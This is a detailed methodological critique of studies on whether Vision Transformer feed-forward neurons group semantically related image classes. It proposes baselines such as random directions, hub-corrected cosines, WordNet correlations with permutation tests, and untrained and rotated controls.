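Each cell of P is the cosine between one class row and one value vector. It is close to 1 if the neuron pushes a token straight towards the class and close to 0 if the neuron has almost no direct effect on the class's score.

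A layer's class-value agreement score for a class is the highest cosine similarity between that class and any value vector in the layer. In the deeper blocks, the scores were significantly higher than in a network with random weights, and the feed-forward layers reached higher peaks than the attention layers.

The comparison with random weights is necessary because the score is well above zero even by chance. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is typically within about 0.04 of zero, but the highest of 3,072 such cosines is about 0.13. A class therefore needs a score clearly above 0.13 to suggest more than chance. This calculation isn't in the paper.

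A layer can get a high agreement score without its neurons grouping related classes. If each of 1,000 neurons copied the row of a different class, every class would get a perfect score of 1, but no neuron would promote more than one class. A neuron that promotes a whole group scores lower. If five classes have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, a vector that points equally towards all five has a cosine of only 0.77 with each. The score therefore favours layers with one neuron per class, where classes overlap least.

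A second measure, the key-value agreement rate, uses images. For each token, it finds the five neurons whose keys respond most strongly and the five classes that each neuron promotes most. The token counts as a success if the image's correct class is among these classes. The lists cover at most 25 of the 1,000 classes, so if the neurons were unrelated to the image, at most about 2.5% of tokens would succeed.

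In the feed-forward layers, this rate peaked in the penultimate blocks. In nearly every variant of the network, the rate in those blocks was significantly higher for images the network classified correctly than for those it got wrong. This is useful evidence because it connects what activates a neuron with what the neuron promotes.

However, the rate only involves the correct class. A neuron that promotes five dog breeds succeeds on a picture of a collie whether or not it also fires on the other four breeds. A direct test of grouping would compare, for every neuron, the classes it promotes most with the classes whose images activate it most. If both lists consist of the same five breeds, the neuron groups those breeds both in the images it responds to and in the classes it promotes.

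The exception among the variants was a ViT that classifies from the average of its patch tokens instead of the class token. Its value vectors didn't match the classes in the same way, and it made little use of the key-value mechanism. Vilas and colleagues suspect that it spreads its class information over many value vectors. It still classified 84.13% of their images correctly, compared with 85.69% for the standard ViT-B/16. A network can evidently recognise objects about as well without neurons that line up with classes, so a result from one kind of ViT may not apply to the other.

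### The listed examples

The lists that Vilas and colleagues chose by manual inspection cover 14 value vectors, seven in ViT-B/32 and seven in ViT-B/16, all in block 11 of 12. The table shows six of them, with descriptions that aren't from the paper.

| Network | Classes promoted most | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball | ball games |
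| ViT-B/32 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web | spiders, similar animals and webs |
| ViT-B/32 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana | fruit, and a tray |
| ViT-B/16 | collie, border collie, kelpie, kuvasz, Eskimo dog | dogs |
| ViT-B/16 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola | things found in or near water |
| ViT-B/16 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran | furry animals, and a catamaran |

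The classes are related in several ways. Collies and kelpies are both dogs. People use rackets and tennis balls together. A water buffalo and a gondola have little in common except water, so the neuron associated with both may promote a background. A tester who accepts any of these relations after seeing the lists will rarely find a list that fails.

The list with the catamaran could come from a neuron that promotes two unrelated concepts, or from one that promotes only small furry animals, if the catamaran ranked fifth by scoring slightly higher than hundreds of other classes. Printing the cosines next to the names would distinguish these cases, but the paper gives only the names.

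The lists also don't show how common such neurons are. Each block has 3,072 value vectors, yet the highest index in the ViT-B/32 list is 40 and the highest in the ViT-B/16 list is 26. This suggests that Vilas and colleagues read through the first few dozen vectors and kept about one in six for ViT-B/32 and one in four for ViT-B/16. If so, they didn't search the whole layer for flattering examples. But the vectors they skipped may have had mixed lists, and the paper doesn't describe them. Scoring all 3,072 lists automatically would give the percentage of such neurons in a block.

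### Why a random direction can return related classes

Even that percentage would need a baseline, because related classes may have similar rows in the class matrix, as noted earlier for the last block. Any vector with a high dot product with one such row will also have a high dot product with the others, so the classes would appear together because of the class matrix rather than anything specific to the value vector.

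There is good evidence that class matrices have this structure. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how far apart two classes are by

D = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j)

where u_i and u_j are the rows of the classifier's matrix for the two classes. They did this for ten networks, including ViT-B/16, and combined the results. The nearest neighbours of "hen" were other birds, those of "holster" were weapons, and those of "coral reef" were marine organisms. The groups in ViT-B/16 alone closely matched the combined ones.

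If a tester draws a random direction, with each coordinate from a normal distribution, and multiplies it by the class matrix, the correlation between two classes' scores equals the cosine between their rows. Suppose, for illustration, that this cosine is 0.7 for collie and border collie. When collie gets the highest of the 1,000 scores, border collie is in the top five roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for a class whose cosine with collie is 0. So lists from meaningless directions will often contain related classes, along with a few unrelated ones like catamaran.

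A network with random weights can't reveal this, because its class matrix is random too and has no neighbouring classes to return. The fair comparison projects random directions onto the trained class matrix. A tester can do this in four steps:

1. Draw 3,072 random directions, one for each neuron in the block.
2. Multiply them by the trained class matrix and keep the five highest classes for each.
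3. Compute the average relatedness of the ten class pairs in each list, using a measure that doesn't come from the network.
4. Do the same for the real value vectors and compare the two sets of averages.

If the classes in the real lists are no more related than those in the random lists, the lists show only that the class matrix is well organised. A stricter version of the test draws random directions with the same covariance as the real value vectors, because those vectors may already concentrate in the part of the space where the classes lie.

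A neuron that beats the random directions may still not promote a group. If its value vector were an exact copy of the collie row, its top five classes would be collie and the four classes nearest to collie, just like the list of dogs in the table. But if the collie and border collie rows have a cosine of 0.7, this neuron scores 1.0 for collie and 0.7 for border collie, while a vector halfway between the rows scores 0.92 for both. Only the second pattern fits a neuron that promotes sheepdogs as a group.

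The network learned the structure of the class matrix, so that structure is not an artefact, and it is a real sense in which the network treats collies and border collies as similar. The question is whether individual neurons add anything to it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) faced a similar problem in language models, where tasks from the same domain shared neurons but also had similar prompts. The study measured prompt similarity in four ways and found that tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after controlling for each measure. Research on ViTs could control for the similarity of the class rows in the same way.

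### Measuring distinctness

The simplest measure of distinctness is the overlap between two neurons' lists of top images, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list contains 20 of the 50,000 validation images, two unrelated neurons share 0.008 images on average, so even one shared image is notable.

Two neurons can respond to the same thing even if their lists of top images don't overlap. If two dog neurons ranked the validation set's 6,000 or so dogs in unrelated orders, their top-20 lists would have only about 0.07 images in common on average. Comparing how similar images are between the lists with how similar they are within each list avoids this problem. The two similarities would be about equal for two dog neurons, but for a dog neuron and a truck neuron, the similarity within lists would be much higher.

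Comparing each neuron with its closest counterpart, as well as with the average neuron, is important because an average can hide duplicates. If every neuron in a block had exactly one duplicate, half the neurons would be redundant. But each would resemble only one of the 3,071 others, so the average similarity over all pairs would still be low.

Activations over the whole collection give a second measure. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses this correlation to match neurons u and v from two networks:

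sim(u, v) = (1/N) Σ [(m_u − μ_u)/σ_u] × [(m_v − μ_v)/σ_v]

Here m is a neuron's activation on one token, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and the sum covers all N tokens. The formula works equally well for two neurons in the same network, and a block of ViT-Base has about 4.7 million pairs to compare. Unlike the top images, it includes weak activations. It also treats a neuron for dogs' heads and a neuron for dogs' legs as different, because they fire on different patches. If the tester first reduces each neuron's activations to their maximum per image, these two neurons will look alike. Either choice is reasonable if the tester makes it in advance.

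A third measure is the number of neurons per concept, or distinct label. Dorszewski and colleagues found that it fell from the first layers to the last, but it depends heavily on the label list. If each of a block's 3,072 neurons is named after one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average can't fall below about 3.1, however distinct the neurons are.

Some published measures of distinctness are partly circular. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images, focusing on neurons in the language model that produces the answer. A neuron's score for a word is its activation multiplied by the amount its output weights raise that word. To test whether neurons are specific, they compared the neurons' scores for related concepts with their scores for random ones. With one related and one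 random concept per neuron, the average scores in LLaVA were 3.549 for related concepts and 0.018 for random ones.

The gap between related and random concepts is very large, but Pan and colleagues defined a neuron's related concepts as the ones with the highest probability for that neuron. Concepts chosen this way will score higher than random ones for nearly any neuron, including one that promotes five unrelated words. Choosing the related concepts from a dictionary or a taxonomy would make the comparison fair. The results for larger numbers of concepts add little, because the average score falls by a factor of five, within rounding, when the number of concepts rises from 10 to 50. This happens in all three systems that Pan and colleagues tested, as one would expect if only the first ten concepts had scores above zero.

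One example from Pan and colleagues is closer to the table described here. For a photograph of a hotel lobby, they took eight words from the caption and the top neuron for each. The neurons' scores for their own words ranged from 0.14 to 1.00, and none of the other 56 scores was above 0.03. This separation is partly due to choosing the best neuron for each word. Even the closely related words "hotel" and "lobby" show almost no overlap. If we looked only at the top neuron for each concept, we would conclude that related concepts don't overlap, but the overlap may appear only among neurons further down the ranking.

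### Which neurons a class relies on

Wang and colleagues provide the main evidence on class overlap in ViTs. For the 50 validation images of each ImageNet class, they counted how often their path search, which picks one neuron per block for each image, selected each neuron. Dividing by the number of selections in the block gives the neuron utilisation matrix M_c of class c, which for ViT-Base has 12 rows and 3,072 columns. A value of 0.6 means that the search selected that neuron for 30 of the 50 images. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their matrices, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers:

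s = (M₁ · M₂) / (|M₁| |M₂|)

With 1,000 classes, this gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities. For each of the four networks, Wang and colleagues picked three classes at random and showed pictures sampled from the 5% of classes most similar to each class and the 5% least similar. They conclude that classes with similar neuron use also tend to be similar in meaning.

Choosing the classes at random is good practice, but readers still have to judge the evidence by looking at pictures. The paper reports no correlation between its neuron similarities and any independent measure of relatedness. Showing only the two extremes also makes a modest relationship look strong. Suppose neuron similarity and relatedness have a correlation of 0.3, so one explains only 9% of the variation in the other. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the top 5% and bottom 5% will still differ in relatedness by about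 1.2 standard deviations, which is easy to see in pictures. The paper doesn't show the 90% of classes in between, where the relationship would look much weaker.

A second study of class overlap in ViTs has the same limitation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the connections a network needs to recognise a class by removing those that barely affected the class's score. The remaining connections form the class's circuit. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many more connections with each other than with those for revolvers or a fish, and the revolver circuit was most similar to the rifle circuit. These are also selected examples. The connections run between attention heads and whole feed-forward modules, so the study can't show whether two classes use the same neurons within a module.

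Their method has a clear advantage over the path search because it compares each photograph with a copy in which software has erased the object. This should keep connections that respond only to the background out of the circuit. When Bersch and colleagues gave networks only the background of an image, about 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. Related classes could therefore share neurons because their photographs have similar backgrounds, such as lawns or kitchens.

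Żukowska and colleagues also found that two circuits for the same class overlap by 0.6 to 0.8 when they come from different sets of images, which sets a ceiling for comparisons between classes. With 50 images per class, the utilisation matrix is likely to be noisy too. Computing the cosine between two halves of each class, with 25 images in each, would show how similar a class is to itself. If collies had a cosine of 0.5 with themselves and 0.4 with border collies, the two breeds would use nearly the same neurons, even though 0.4 looks low.

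### How hub neurons create overlap

The cosine between two classes can be high even if they share no neuron that is specific to them. Suppose that, in one block, the search selects the same hub neuron for 30 of the 50 images of class A and 30 of the 50 images of class B. For the other 20 images of each class, it selects a neuron that only that class uses. The cosine is

(30 × 30) / (30² + 20²) = 900/1300 = 0.69

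Collies and fire engines could have only one neuron in common, which the search would select for most images of any class.

Hubs are even more of a problem when the cosine covers all the blocks at once. Suppose the search selects the same hub for every image in one block, and a different neuron for every image of both classes in each of the other 11. The classes then share no neurons in those 11 blocks. But the hub contributes 50² = 2,500 to the squared length of each matrix, and the other blocks together contribute only 11 × 50 = 550. The cosine is still 2,500/3,050, or 0.82, because squaring gives so much weight to neurons that the search selects often.

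Counting each neuron once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the first example, each class uses two neurons, and the classes share one of the three neurons used in total, so their overlap is 0.33 when it should be 0.

A better remedy is to subtract each neuron's average over all 1,000 classes before computing the cosine. The next table gives an example with one block, where every class uses a hub for 40 of its images, a neuron shared with nine related classes for 5, and its own neuron for the other 5.

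| Pair of classes | Neurons in common | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | hub and group neuron | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | hub only | 0.97 | about 0 |

The original cosines are so close that small random differences between images could reverse their order. The subtraction removes the hub's effect and makes the shared group neuron clearly visible. In a real network, classes would also differ in how often they use the hub, and two classes that use it heavily would have a high cosine even if their images were unrelated.

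It isn't known how many of the neurons on the paths are hubs, but there are two reasons to suspect that some are. If the program follows the printed formula for the joint score, the search can select neurons that are strongly active but have no effect on the output. Hubs are also common among highly active neurons in language models. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different school-like subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects overlapped heavily. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects overlapped more than dissimilar ones, and in layer 35 the overlap rose again for all pairs. A single figure for the whole network would have mixed the layers that distinguish between subjects with those that don't, so class overlap is best computed separately for each block.

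### Correlating overlap with WordNet

The missing test is whether more closely related classes share more neurons, across all pairs of classes. The 1,000 ImageNet classes form 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. Each pair needs a relatedness score that doesn't depend on the network and a neuron similarity score, for which the cosine after subtracting averages is suitable.

WordNet is a convenient source for the second number. It is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with general terms such as "animal" near the top and specific ones such as "Labrador retriever" at the bottom. As *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) explains, the ImageNet labels come from WordNet, so every class already has a place in it. The usual path similarity between two entries is

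similarity = 1 / (1 + number of steps between them)

An entry has a similarity of 1 with itself. Two breeds directly below the same entry are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1/3. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) computed such matrices with NLTK, a free software library, for two smaller sets of images.

*A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) ran a similar test. It represented each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a vector and correlated the similarities between the vectors with nine WordNet similarity measures. It used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. This also suits the neuron test, because path similarity has only a few possible values and there is no reason to expect a linear relationship. The paper also computed a separate correlation for each class, comparing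 its vector similarities to the other 999 classes with its WordNet similarities to them. Reporting the spread of these 1,000 correlations in the neuron test would show whether class overlap is general or limited to, say, dogs.

The classes are distributed unevenly. About 400 are animals, so roughly 48% of the pairs consist of an animal and something else. A network could produce a clear overall correlation just by using different neurons for animals and other things, even if collies shared no more neurons with border collies than with goldfish. Repeating the test separately within the animals and within the other classes would reveal this. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), which studied a different kind of neural network, found the same unevenness in a set of 100 classes. For each class, it ranked all the others by similarity and used the ranks instead of the raw scores.

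Judging whether the correlation is significant needs some care. A standard formula would treat the 499,500 pairs as independent and find even a correlation of 0.005 highly significant. But each class appears in 999 pairs, so one odd class affects 999 data points. The solution is to permute the class labels:

1. Compute the correlation between the two tables.
2. Shuffle the class names of one table, moving each class's row and column together, and compute the correlation again.
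3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 9,999 times.
4. Add 1 to the number of shuffled correlations that are at least as high as the real one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling the class names in one table keeps all the similarities and the dependence between them, and breaks only the link between the two tables. Suppose that dog and cat are the only related pair among dog, cat, truck and cake, and the only pair that shares neurons. The correlation over the six pairs is then a perfect 1. But 4 of the 24 ways to assign the four names leave dog and cat as the matching pair, so the p-value is 4/24, or 0.17, and even this perfect correlation is not significant.

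Neuroscientists use a similar procedure. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) compared tables of similarity between neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and tested the correlations against shuffled data. In one visual area, 95% of the shuffled correlations were below 0.020, so the real ones didn't have to be large to be significant. The study also grouped the neurons using seven of each neuron's 15 top images and computed the correlations from the other eight. A ViT test could similarly use half of each class's images to choose the block or the selection rule, and the other half for the final test.

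A significant result would show only that the correlation is greater than zero. Controlling for the similarity between class rows, as in the language-model study of tasks and prompts, would help to interpret it. If the correlation disappears under this control in the last block, where neurons act directly on the class scores, it probably comes from the class matrix. In earlier blocks, the control may remove too much, since the way those neurons group the classes could be what makes the class rows similar.

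The other check is to use a second measure of relatedness, because WordNet covers only one kind. It places tennis balls among balls and rackets elsewhere, and it puts spider webs far from spiders. Networks may also group classes by appearance. When Bersch and colleagues used distances derived from classifiers, they found that recognition declined steadily as an object's distance from its background grew. With WordNet distances, the curve had a different shape. If neuron overlap correlates with classifier distance but not with WordNet distance, the network groups classes that look alike or appear in similar scenes, and the claim that it groups them by meaning needs to be weakened.

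## Comparing with untrained, rotated and shuffled controls

A neuron's images can look related for reasons other than learned meaning, and there is a control for each. Fish and dolphins both appear in blue water, so even a network with random weights may respond to them similarly. Comparing with an untrained network tests for this. Dogs may stand out along many directions in a layer, in which case single neurons are no more meaningful than other directions. Rotating the layer's activations tests for that. Two classes can also share neurons only because a hub neuron is selected for every class, which can be tested by shuffling the selected neurons.

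### What each control removes

An untrained network has the same architecture and processes the same photographs, but its weights are random. Its neurons can still respond to colour, brightness and coarse layout. If the images that activate them most are as similar to one another as those for trained neurons, learning can't explain the similarity.

The results of a random-weight control depend on how the weights are randomised. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that had their weights from before training with models that had new random weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Autoencoders trained on the matched models gave results closer to those from the trained model, perhaps because the weights had the right size, so matched weights are the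 stricter control. A tester can also randomise only the keys of one block in a ViT and leave the earlier blocks trained. If neurons with random keys group related images as well as the real ones do, the earlier blocks have already grouped the images and this block's keys add nothing.

A rotation multiplies a layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix Q. This loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers the original activations. But each new axis mixes all the neurons, so the rotation removes whatever was special about single neurons.

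Rotation doesn't change some scores, such as the cosine similarity between classes' average activations. Suppose two neurons have average activations of (2, 1) on dogs and (1, 2) on cats. The cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. After a 45-degree rotation, the averages are (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12), and the cosine is still 0.8. This score shows that dogs and cats lie close together in the layer, but it can't show that they share neurons. Overlap between lists of selected neurons changes under rotation, because selection depends on the individual axes.

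The MonoSemanticity score has the opposite problem. Each rotated axis sums thousands of activations, so its values are roughly bell-shaped and its score is as uninformative as a token coordinate's. Neurons could beat rotated axes on this score simply because they are inactive on more images. A fairer test compares the similarity of the top 100 images for each neuron and each rotated axis.

A shuffle keeps each neuron's total number of selections, and with it the hubs, but breaks the link between neurons and classes. There are two ways to do this, and they give very different results. In the earlier hub example, the search selects one hub for 30 of the 50 images of each class and a neuron of the class's own for the other 20, so unrelated classes have a cosine of 0.69. Suppose all 1,000 classes follow this pattern:

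- Shuffling each neuron's 1,000 class counts separately gives an average cosine of about 0.74. This correctly shows that 0.69 is no more than hubs produce.
- Shuffling the class labels of individual images turns every class into a random mixture of the same images, and the cosine rises to about 0.98. Against this baseline, almost any real pair of classes would seem to share too few neurons.

The next table shows what each control can answer about the three statements in the clustering claim.

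| Control | Coherence | Distinctness | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Did learning make a neuron's images alike? | Did learning make neurons differ from one another? | How much overlap comes from photographs that look similar? |
| Rotated activations | Do neurons do better than random mixtures of neurons? | Are concepts on separate neurons, or only in separate directions? | Is the overlap specific to neurons? (Only for selected neurons) |
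| Shuffled selections | Little help | Little help | How much overlap comes from hubs? |

Coherence and distinctness therefore need the untrained network and the rotation, while class overlap needs the untrained network and the shuffle.

### Class overlap in an untrained ViT

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, ran the untrained control on the hidden units of the feed-forward modules in a ViT-Base, the same kind of neuron as in the clustering claim. They used a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish, insects and trees.

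For each superclass, they ranked neurons by the ratio of their average absolute activation on the superclass to their average on all of CIFAR-100, and kept the highest-ranked ones. They chose how many to keep by aiming for a specific drop in accuracy when those neurons were removed. On average they kept 12.5% of the neurons, or about 4,600 of 36,864, with a spread of 6.0 percentage points between superclasses.

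The ratio is a sensible defence against hubs, because a neuron that is equally active on everything scores about 1. However, it can favour nearly silent neurons. A neuron that averages 0.003 on fish and 0.001 overall has the same ratio as one that averages 3 on fish and 1 overall, although the first hardly affects the network.

The printed formula for the ratio seems to be upside down:

score = (average on the reference images) / (ε + average on the superclass)

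Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 on fish and 0.5 on the reference images, and another averages 0.1 on fish and 0.5 on the reference images. The formula gives 0.25 for the first and 5 for the second, so it would select the neuron that responds less to fish. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) introduced the method that the ViT study follows, and its definition puts the target dataset in the numerator, which gives scores of 4 and 0.2. A sentence elsewhere in that paper names the datasets in the reverse order, which may be the source of the error. The experiments also suggest that the formula is a misprint, because removing the selected neurons hurt the target superclass more than most others. Anyone who reuses the method should still run these two examples through the code.

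The overlap between two superclasses is the share of one superclass's neurons that the other also has. Pochinkov and colleagues computed it for all pairs, in the trained ViT and in one with random weights. The overall pattern looked quite similar in both networks, although the sizes of the overlaps differed. They describe three changes from the random to the trained network:

- More pairs had overlaps close to the median.
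- The most extreme overlaps shrank, roughly in proportion to how dissimilar the classes seem.
- Some related classes with little overlap in the random network gained a lot. Their example is "vehicles 1", which includes buses and motorcycles, and "vehicles 2", which includes tanks and tractors.

The similarity between the networks weakens any study that reports class overlap without this control, since much of the pattern seems to exist before training. The gain for the two vehicle groups is better evidence for the clustering claim, because buses and tanks are related in meaning but don't look much alike.

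Pochinkov and colleagues see the similarity as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task on its own. This seems a stretch, because the argument needs a trained network that started from those random weights, and the paper describes the untrained model only as a single random seed. If that seed is unrelated to the trained ViT, neuron 500 in one network does not correspond to neuron 500 in the other. A simpler explanation is that both networks process the same photographs, and superclasses with similar colours and layouts excite similar neurons in almost any network.

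The overlaps also need a chance baseline, which depends on the size of each set and isn't always 12.5%. If the fish set contains 6.5% of all neurons and the set for people contains 18.5%, then by chance 18.5% of the fish neurons would be in the set for people, but only 6.5% of the neurons for people would be in the fish set. The chance level is higher still if the sets are concentrated in the same blocks. For example, if every superclass took its 12.5% from the same half of the network, two unrelated sets would share 25% of their neurons. An untrained network also has no accuracy to lose, so the rule that sets the number of neurons can't work there. The paper gives the same 12.5% for both networks without explaining how the neurons in the untrained one were chosen.

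With only one random seed, it is impossible to tell how much the untrained overlap of a given pair varies by chance. The paper reports a "definite correlation" between trained and untrained overlaps, but gives no coefficient. Its list of limitations acknowledges that the interpretation is "somewhat qualitative" and would benefit from more rigorous statistics. A stronger version of the experiment would take four steps:

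1. List the related pairs among the 190 pairs of superclasses before computing any overlap.
2. Compute the overlaps in the trained ViT and in, say, 20 untrained ones, separately for each block.
3. Subtract the average untrained overlap from the trained overlap of each pair.
4. Test whether related pairs gained more than unrelated pairs by shuffling the names of the superclasses.

### Do the selected neurons have similar keys?

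Pochinkov and colleagues also grouped each block's neurons by their keys, using balanced k-means and no images. The idea is that neurons with similar keys tend to fire together. Ordinary k-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The balanced version also makes the groups equal in size. With 96 groups per block, each contains 32 of the 3,072 neurons.

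They then checked whether the neurons selected for a superclass fall into a few of these groups. They selected the same share of neurons in every block, counted how many fell in each group, sorted the groups from highest to lowest count, and plotted the running total. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and 1 if they are all in one group. The selected neurons were more concentrated in a few groups in the trained ViT than in the untrained one, and the concentration was stronger in the earlier blocks.

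The scale from 0.5 to 1 is misleading for this experiment. A block has about 384 selected neurons, which fill at least 12 groups of 32, so the highest possible area is about 0.94. A random selection would give an area of about 0.63 rather than 0.5. The groups would average four selected neurons, but some would have seven and others one, and sorting puts the fullest groups first. The paper doesn't include this calculation. It doesn't affect the comparison between the two networks, but an area of 0.65 would be barely above chance.

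The result also follows partly from how keys work. Two neurons with nearly the same key respond to nearly the same images, so a rule based on activations will tend to select both. Random keys are almost at right angles to one another, so an untrained network has no such near-duplicates. The experiment therefore suggests that training gives neurons similar keys. That counts against distinctness, and it doesn't show whether the images that activate a group of neurons with similar keys are related in meaning.

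### Rotation tests

Before Vision Transformers existed, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found the images x with the highest values of φ(x) · eᵢ, where φ(x) is the vector of activations in a layer and eᵢ picks out neuron i, and then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single neurons. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, rather than in individual neurons.

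The evidence was rows of example images, with no score. It is especially weak for the digits because there are only ten numerals, so a row of similar-looking ones is easy to get. Each row, whether for a single neuron or a random direction, contained at most three different numerals.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested two hypotheses by counting interpretable units before and after a rotation. The count should stay the same if interpretable concepts appear in most directions, and fall if training aligns concepts with individual units.

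"Network Dissection" examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, it marked the 0.5% of image positions where the unit was most active and compared them with the regions people had outlined for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

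A random rotation reduced this number by 80%, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. The rotated layer could still support exactly the same classifications, because a network can undo the rotation before the next layer. So a layer can be just as useful without interpretable axes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a random direction may have a few top images that look alike without matching any one labelled concept across a whole collection. Coherence, as defined for the clustering claim, is closer to what Szegedy and colleagues looked at, so the 80% drop doesn't settle whether neurons' top images are more alike than those of rotated axes. Testing that requires applying the same coherence score to both neurons and rotated axes.

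Other results favour the neuron axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks it tested. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing single units harmed particular classes more selectively than removing randomly rotated directions did. However, units were only slightly more important than random directions for overall accuracy.

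Bau and colleagues also followed their AlexNet through training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps, and networks with different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Someone testing a ViT could use copies saved during training as a series of controls between the untrained and fully trained networks.

### Why the activation function matters

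A feed-forward module applies GELU to each hidden unit separately, so its neurons are not interchangeable with other directions. Rotating the inputs before GELU and rotating back afterward changes what the network computes. For example, if two hidden units have inputs of (2, −2), GELU turns them into about (1.95, −0.05). If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply GELU and rotate back, we get about (2.00, −2.00).

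The residual stream, the running total that each token carries from block to block, has no such function. If we rotated every token, and rotated the weights that read and write tokens to match, the network's outputs would stay the same. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves this for an idealised class of networks, and for any invertible change of coordinates, not just rotations. Nothing in those networks forces a concept to line up with a token coordinate.

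Experiments support the distinction between layers with and without an activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on both kinds. Rotation lowered interpretability in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not at layers without an activation function in a modified ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt. Those two networks also had far fewer units that matched a concept before rotation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions whose preferred directions seldom coincide with the neuron axes, and attributed the alignment it observed to those functions. It cautioned that other parts of a network may also have preferred directions.

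In practice the residual stream isn't fully symmetrical either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that training gives some coordinates different statistics from the rest. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar patterns recur along single coordinates in independently trained language models. It suggests that these patterns may come from a few feed-forward neurons that write to each coordinate, but does not test this.

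According to the same study, a special axis need not be monosemantic. GELU can make a network's hidden units behave differently from random directions, but a unit can still respond to both dogs and trucks.

This affects how to interpret the earlier studies of token coordinates and module outputs, both of which are in the residual stream. Rotation should reduce their grouping of related images only slightly, so it would be unsurprising if they did no better than rotated axes. The reduction should be much larger for hidden units. If the hidden units of a trained ViT did no better than rotated axes, the network might still group related images, but the claim that its neurons do so would be seriously weakened. The rotation tests described here all used convolutional networks, so the expected drop in a ViT is a prediction.

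### Interpretability scores on untrained networks

An untrained control only helps if the score can distinguish trained from untrained networks. Heap and colleagues found that a popular score often fails to do this. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A second language model wrote an explanation of what activates each feature. It then used only that explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

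Features from the trained and randomised networks got similar scores, especially in the larger models. In another control, the trained network received new random numbers for every word, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell close to chance. The score evidently detects structure in the text, and a random network preserves that structure. If activations are a sparse mixture of underlying features, multiplying them by a random matrix gives another sparse mixture of the same features, and an autoencoder can still find them. Photographs probably have this kind of structure too.

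Heap and colleagues did separate the networks with a simpler measure, the number of different words that activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the random models, features mostly kept responding to one or a few words. Someone testing a ViT could similarly check how well a patch's average colour and brightness predict each neuron's activation. An untrained neuron that responds to blue patches may have very similar top images because they share that colour.

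*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the dimensions of language models, without training an autoencoder. In randomly initialised versions of the models, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in Mistral 7B. A search without labels found one candidate in Mistral, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". However, average scores in the random models were still 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones.

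The two findings are compatible if high scores on untrained networks come largely from the autoencoder. An autoencoder is trained, so it can learn the structure of its inputs even when they come from a random network. Reading single neurons involves no such extra training, so high scores on an untrained ViT may be less of a problem for neurons than for learned features. This is a guess until someone tests both on the same network.

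In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well in tests that edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance.

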